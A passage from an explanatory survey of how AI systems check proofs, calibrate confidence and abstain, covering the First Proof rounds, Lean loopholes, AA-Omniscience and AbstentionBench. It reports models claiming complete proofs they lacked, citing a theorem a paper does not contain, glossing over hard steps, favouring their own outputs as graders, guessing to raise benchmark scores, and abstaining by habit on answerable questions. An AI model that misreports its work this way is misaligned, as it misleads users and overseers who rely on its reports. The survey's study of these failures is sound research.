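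A grader can also reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) checks for this by comparing the errors a model reports with those that human referees found in the same proof. The test blocks access to the referees' website so the model can't look up their reports. Another model decides whether the two sets of errors match, so the test still depends partly on a model's judgment.

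A model may also be biased toward its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models scored their own summaries above other texts that people considered equally good. However, Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred stronger models' answers to their own. Both findings concern preferences between texts. To test for this bias in proofs, one would have to measure whether a model accepts its own wrong proofs more often than equally bad proofs by others.

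Developers try to limit bias and shared errors by using several graders. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* scores its model's proofs with three models that had no part in writing them: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. If their scores differ too much, each grades the proof again after reading the others' assessments, and the lowest score counts.

Such panels can look more unanimous than they are. In an example from *Viva La Vida* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro produced two false claims, that it had solved a problem and that a known mathematical bound was too weak. A Gemini checker found fatal flaws in the proof despite sharing an origin with the model that wrote it, and a GPT checker also rejected the proof. The Claude checker returned only a technical error, which the software recorded as a third rejection. That was harmless here, but the same fault could make the panel reject a correct proof.

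### Research proofs in front of expert referees

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research questions that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so that no model can have seen the answers. *First Proof* (2026) presented the first ten questions in February, with encrypted solutions. The Sociable reports that when the organisers tested models including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct.

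OpenAI then attempted the problems with an unreleased model and some feedback from human experts. Scientific American reported that the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, thought six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) lowered this to at least five, after the company concluded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia appeared to solve six, with experts divided on one. People had helped OpenAI decide which of its proofs to trust, so its figures are weak evidence of whether the model could have told on its own. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers also found some submissions nearly impossible to check.

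The second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was much stricter. The organisers ran four systems themselves and recruited 30 mathematicians as referees. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which a referee would trust a specialist to make without another review.

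| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

(A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem.)

Of the 39 solutions, 22 did not pass. The summaries of the referees' reports describe four of the 22 as openly incomplete. ProofCouncil's attempt at a geometry problem, for instance, made some progress and included a clear statement that the main result was unproved. A fifth solution opened with a note that it was partial but mostly read as though it were complete. Three of these five came from Momus, whose developers reported that a fault had made the surrounding software insert disclaimers into some outputs.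 Some of the admissions may therefore have come from that software rather than the model.

In other solutions, ChatGPT claimed to have a proof when it did not. For the geometry problem, it quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, it claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known result. The result holds "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of probability zero, but the proof needed it to hold everywhere. ChatGPT had called this step the key point. The referees noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

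OpenAI's prompt may have encouraged such claims. It told the model to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof, which left little room for an honest partial answer. But systems with other prompts also overclaimed. Abouzaid and colleagues report that solutions repeatedly covered routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a source that didn't support the claim. A checker that counted how many steps were sound would rate these proofs highly. Several systems had tried to check their citations, but many errors remained.

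The experts didn't always agree either. They debated whether to reject one solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a crucial claim that was probably true but appeared nowhere in the literature.

For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers changed the scoring so that a wrong solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank page or an admitted partial result received zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, a system would raise its expected score by submitting only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

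First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. The difference suggests that extra work and checking help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from more attempts. A system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 solved none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

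Anthropic's entry, Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, three of its other five solutions were correct and two were wrong. If Siege would have failed all five problems it skipped, declining them raised its share of correct solutions from 30% to 60%, which was still below GPT-6 Astra's 70%. The problems and scoring differed between rounds, so these results can't show how much the systems' judgment improved after June.

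### What tests and Lean can check

An outside checker won't necessarily make the same mistakes as the model. For software, the usual checker is a set of tests that run the program and compare its output with the expected result. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. For example, a program that should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the second will pass if the only test inputs are 2 and 5, then 1 and 9. Even a program that behaves correctly in every case may be too poorly written for a project to accept.

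Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, provides a stronger guarantee because its proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In the terms of the worked example, b is almost zero, so an accepted proof is almost certainly valid even if the model needed thousands of attempts to find it. A model can therefore make many attempts and use Lean to reject the invalid proofs, which is useful on hard problems where most of the answers an unreliable checker approves are wrong.

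Users still have to watch for loopholes. Lean lets an author mark a missing proof with a placeholder, add new axioms, or rely on the output of compiled code. *h1* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems in Lean, screened proofs for all three. The screening excluded 35 accepted proofs by another system, across nine runs, because they relied on compiled code. Those proofs required trust in more than Lean's core checker, though the theorems could still be true.

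Lean also can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. The system in *h1* proved eight statements from a public collection of conjectures, but two of them had errors that had to be fixed first. One described a property of a graph, a network of points and links, but the conjecture was about the graph's complement, which links exactly the points that the graph doesn't. A proof of the uncorrected statement could have passed every check without settling the conjecture.

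Contestants make this mistake too. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), evaluators examined four Lean files submitted for one conjecture. One was a complete and correct proof, one proved only partial results, and two had major problems and didn't state the theorem properly.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original, which is usually much less work than reading the whole proof but still takes time. When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer pointed out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in research mathematics.

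Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement or set of tests to check an answer against. Users who can't check an answer themselves have to rely on the model's confidence in it.

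## Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

When people can't check a model's answer, its confidence helps them only if its confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. Researchers usually study this through calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

To measure a model's calibration, a tester collects many answers with a confidence figure for each, groups them by confidence, and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

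| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |

Calibration error summarizes the gaps between the model's confidence and its accuracy in one number. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 20.5 points. The root mean square (RMS) version is 21.3 points. It squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The model is overconfident, since its confidence is higher than its accuracy in every group.

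A model can have a low calibration error and still give bad answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that always answered wrongly and claimed 0% confidence would have no calibration error. A model can also be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

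### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways, which can give different results. One is to read the model's token probabilities, such as the 0.7 it might give to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It works less well for longer answers, because the model splits its probability among the many ways to word them.

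Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, and a stated "90%" may not match its token probabilities or how often its answers are correct.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked certain, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing. Like rerunning a task, this method can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

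### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For other questions, they introduced two measures, P(True) and P(IK). To get P(True), they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". P(IK), short for "I know", is an estimate of whether the model can answer a question, made without reference to any particular answer.

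OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that post-training can damage calibration. The report compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers A to D with its accuracy. The model was well calibrated after training on next-token prediction, but clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

The training loss explains why models start out well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 90% to its preferred answer on two-option questions and is right 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.76, and lowering its confidence to 70% would reduce the loss to 0.61. Next-token prediction therefore pushes probabilities towards the true frequencies. A reward for correct final answers has no such effect, because it depends only on which answer the model gives.

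The harm that preference training does to calibration may be easy to correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models. Between the stage where the models imitate example answers and the stage where they learn from preferences, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Moon then rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, called the temperature, that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. After this correction, calibration was about equally good at both stages. The models could still separate likely answers from unlikely ones, but their probabilities had become too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar in models trained on human feedback.

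Perfect calibration as a predictor of text isn't desirable in a finished model, because Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated predictor will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a checker that accepts a statement when the model gives it a high enough probability, and tests the checker on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the checker's. If a birthday never appeared in training, the checker can do no better than a coin toss, so nearly every date the model generates for that person will be wrong.

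"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates a minimum error rate for facts such as birthdays from the share that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only on next-token prediction should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

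This proof doesn't show that false answers are inevitable in a finished model. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make up an answer. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, but its stated confidence could still be accurate.

### Stated confidence on very hard questions

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by academic experts. The organisers asked models to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The last two rows below use Scale AI's figures from February 2026, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column adds each model's accuracy to its RMS error. The sum is an upper limit on the model's average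 confidence, which can't exceed its accuracy by more than the RMS error.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same calibration error, possibly for different reasons. GPT-5's average confidence was at most 75%, so it must have expressed some doubt. Gemini's could have been as high as 96%, so its error may be lower than GPT-4o's only because more of its confident answers were right. A falling calibration error is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at recognising their mistakes. But accuracy doesn't determine the error, since one model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025)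 leaderboard had an error of only 34 with 20.3% accuracy.

The exam exaggerates overconfidence to some extent. The organisers kept only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, and the organisers partly replicated the finding. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and so counts as overconfident. Still, neither problem is likely to account for errors of 80 points or more.

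### How tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations, by which they mean plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, survive post-training partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests, like the simplest training reward, give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

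"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users' questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than an invented answer.

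Results from two OpenAI models show how the scoring can mislead. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction never to abstain. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
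| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, never abstain | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, never abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its lower accuracy in the first comparison.

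The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini chose its abstentions well. With no instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Forcing it to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so it was right on only about 9% of the extra questions. This is good evidence of judgment, even though abstaining lowered its accuracy score.

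### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is more than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only if the model is more than t likely to be right. The table gives the average result for a model that is 80% sure:

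| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

The same rule produced the 95% threshold in the earlier example of the dog's medicine, where a wrong dose cost 20 points.

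Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea. The American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have done it, and researchers have long used similar penalties to test software. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the rule in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it, and should apply it to the well-known benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination.

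The researchers tested whether better scoring would favour a simple safeguard. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. These results are for the ordinary prompt, which didn't mention scoring. "Net score" is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
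|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every net score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the prompt stated the rule, all four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

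The proposal faces several objections, some raised by Kalai and colleagues themselves. Users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model that follows stated thresholds may still misjudge how much confidence an ordinary question requires. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and treats trivial errors the same as dangerous ones. The proposal also leaves out ambiguous questions, where correctness depends on what the user meant.

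Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, but it is less certain that this causes models to guess. Developers plausibly optimise for those tests. However, the paper's experiment changed prompts and scoring, not training, so it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from this incentive. Developers can also reward abstention even if public leaderboards don't, and GPT-5-mini's results suggest that OpenAI had already started doing so.

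### Do models follow a stated rule?

Stating a threshold helps only if the model compares it with a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. In November 2026, Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions and the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed.

Changing the reply format affected how often the models abstained much more than changing the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold.

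Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines to answer a question when 50% confidence is enough should also decline when 90% is required. Across five thresholds, the models declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model did so on 40%.

To check whether the models lacked an estimate of how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them one of their own answers, gave the probability that it was correct, and stated the rule. If the probability is 70%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in a smaller version of this test. But when these two had to judge their own answers without being given a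 probability, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by less than four points.

The models contained useful information about their accuracy. Moon took P(True), corrected it using questions with known answers, and had a separate program apply a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program accepted 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75, it accepted 17%, and 82% of those were right. However, the correction didn't always transfer. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the results at 0.75 were worse than answering nothing.

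Training a model to follow the rule had mixed results. One model, trained on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, should have answered more often at an untrained threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% of questions instead of 31%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question raised the share it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%, a clear sign of pattern matching. Another version, trained at four thresholds, answered less often as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence still undid that caution.

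These results are for small models. The larger commercial models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the threshold, though perhaps imprecisely. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when it needed only a 10% chance of being right to answer. A high abstention rate in a single test therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes. To show that, the tester has to vary the threshold and check which questions the model declines.

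### AA-Omniscience

The most widely updated comparison of knowledge and abstention is *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web search and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

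One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. The grader, itself a language model, would mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and would treat "I'm not certain" as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, then

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

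Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. It uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, including any it declined to answer.

Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in November 2025, had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 64 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to about 31 of those (0.48 × 64). Subtracting the 31 wrong answers from the 36 correct ones gives an index of about 5, close to the published 4.8. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero.

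Scores are now much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' October 2026 *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index score, there called "Net Score", of 67. It also has the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It did not answer 21 per 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

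Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its accuracy must be well below Claude's. Claude Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), so Gemini's net score is at most 64. Since Gemini gives so few wrong answers, a net score of 64 or less means its accuracy is at most about 66%.

The better model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Suppose Gemini's accuracy is 60%, which would mean about 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Claude would score 67 and Gemini 58. If a wrong answer loses three points, Gemini would score 55 and Claude 43, provided that neither model changed its behaviour.

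### Knowledge and restraint

The leaders have changed considerably in a year. The 2025 figures below come from Jackson and colleagues, and the website Live in the Future reported the GPT-5.5 figures. The last column is calculated from the other two, except for Claude Fable 5.2, where it comes from the net score.

| Date and distinction | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
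|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, joint highest accuracy | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| November 2025, lowest rate | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| April 2026, highest accuracy | GPT-5.5 | 57% | nearly 90% | about 38 |
| Version 1.1, highest accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Version 1.1, lowest rate | Gemini 4 Carbon | at most about 66% | 4% | at most about 4 |

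Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. Rows from different versions aren't strictly comparable, but the harder question set makes the rise in accuracy more impressive.

Models that know more aren't always better at declining to answer when they don't know. GPT-5.5 knew far more than Grok 4 but had a higher hallucination rate, meaning it was more likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates at launch, while the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's. Google now has the lowest rate, and Anthropic has the highest accuracy. The hallucination rate seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model. Small models can also have low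 rates. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index score of zero would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in 2025. Jackson and colleagues note this weakness, though no model they tested attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than half of Claude Fable 5.2's, but Haiku gave nearly twice as many wrong answers per 100 questions because it knew much less.

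A high hallucination rate can result from good judgment. Under the index's rule, a model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time should answer everything, which would earn it 20 points. Because it would never abstain, its hallucination rate would be 100%.

Good judgment shows in which questions a model declines. Suppose that three models would each get 50 out of 100 questions right if they had to answer all of them:

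| How the model abstains | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines 40 questions, 36 of which it would have got wrong | 46 | 14 | 40 | 26% | 32 |
| Declines 40 questions at random | 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% | 0 |
| Answers only the 5 it is surest of | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0% | 5 |

The last model has the lowest hallucination rate, but it withholds 45 answers that would have been right. The top model shows the most useful judgment under this rule, as the index reflects. The last model becomes the better choice when a wrong answer is far worse than no answer.

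AA-Omniscience questions are meant to have one correct answer and to include all the context needed to find it, so a model's only good reason to abstain is that it doesn't know the answer. Real users also ask questions that more knowledge wouldn't settle.

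## What do models do when a question is ambiguous or cannot be answered?

A model can be confident in its answer to a question that makes no sense. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, half of which rested on a false premise. In random pairs of one flawed and one sound question, the models were less confident about the flawed one only 49% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Asking directly whether the premise was sound worked better for four of the five models, but even they rated the flawed question as worse in only about two pairs out of three. Calibration on sound questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles flawed ones.

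### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out the flaw in the question.

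Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of clinical questions. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models that answered more questions correctly were better at spotting incomplete school mathematics problems, but worse at spotting questions that later events had made out of date.

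Reasoning training made two models worse at abstaining. They abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and usually even less when allowed to write more. Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked Tülu 3 through its stages of post-training. The stage that used verifiable rewards reduced abstention, as one would expect from a reward that gives no credit for "I don't know".

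The 24% figure rests on only two pairs of models. The grader was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, real differences would look smaller, because a true abstention rate of 80% would appear as 73% and a true rate of 20% as 27%. But the 88% comes from replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so the grader might misjudge reasoning models more often.

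### Newer models on the same questions

*TIAR* (2026) gives results for later commercial models on parts of AbstentionBench. The GPT-5.2 figures below come from copies of those results on Wizwand's web page *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and the site's pages for the other three datasets. Each figure is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Problem with the question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 |
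|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100 | 83 | 96 |
| Unanswerable mathematics | 62 | 62 | 68 |
| False premise | 56 | 67 | 59 |
| Outdated information | 73 | 20 | 36 |

None of the three models abstained on a mathematics problem that had an answer, but they tried to solve about a third of those that didn't. The samples seem to have been small, since the percentages fit totals of 23, 53, 27 and 56 questions. GPT-5.2's lead in mathematics would then amount to three problems. The last row may also be unfair to newer models. AbstentionBench labels a question as outdated if its answer changed after the training cutoff of the models it originally tested, and a model trained on more recent data may correctly give the new answer.

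Reasoning can help with false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) asked models about false claims, using five levels of wording, from 0 to 4, that took the claim for granted to increasing degrees. Turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B from 74.7% to 80.0% at level 0 and from 36.5% to 55.2% at level 4. These results may differ from those of AbstentionBench because intermediate steps help a model recall a fact that contradicts a claim, but can't supply a number the user left out.

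Models that act for a user should also sometimes refrain from acting. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro refrained in about 60% of the cases where it should have, GPT-5.5 in 53% and GPT-4o in 33%.

### A habit of abstaining, or noticing that the answer is missing?

A model can score well on unanswerable questions by abstaining out of habit, so a fair test pairs each question with a version that differs only in whether a right answer is available.

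Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, did this with two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers. The first version offered the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The second replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight current models answered each version three times. The second column below is calculated from the published scores, and all figures are percentages.

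| Model | Chose the right answer when offered | Abstained when it was offered | Abstained when it was missing | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 63.0 | 74.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
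| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Sonnet 5 abstained almost as often when the right answer was present as when it was absent, so its figure in the fourth column is not good evidence of caution. After a correction for testing eight models, only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed rises in abstention too large to attribute to chance.

The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the small rises in abstention, even though a model can't notice that an answer is missing if it never knew the answer. When the right option was available, Sol chose a wrong one 42% of the time. If those errors came from random guessing among four options, it would also have guessed right about 14% of the time, which leaves about 43% of the questions on which it knew the answer. If it had abstained whenever an answer it knew was missing, its abstention rate would have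 risen by about 43 points instead of 1.9. The same calculation gives Astra a possible rise of about 33 points, three times its actual rise.

Astra's abstentions still seem to reflect some judgment. It answered 37% of the questions that had a right option, and about nine-tenths of those answers were correct. Wilcox and colleagues count its other replies as "false abstentions", but declining to answer is sensible for a model that doesn't know. Another weakness of the test is that language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

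### Do models recognise ambiguity and keep quiet about it?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, argue that models often detect ambiguity in a question but don't mention it when they answer. They took 1,000 real search queries from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They had ten models answer the questions and, in a separate test, judge whether each question was ambiguous.

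Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%. None asked for clarification more than 5% of the time. When Su and Cardie instead asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

But many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions with its accuracy on clear ones, so a model that called everything ambiguous would score 50%.

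| Model | Ambiguous questions classified correctly | Clear questions classified correctly | Balanced accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 62 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 55 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 54 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 51 | 1.9 |

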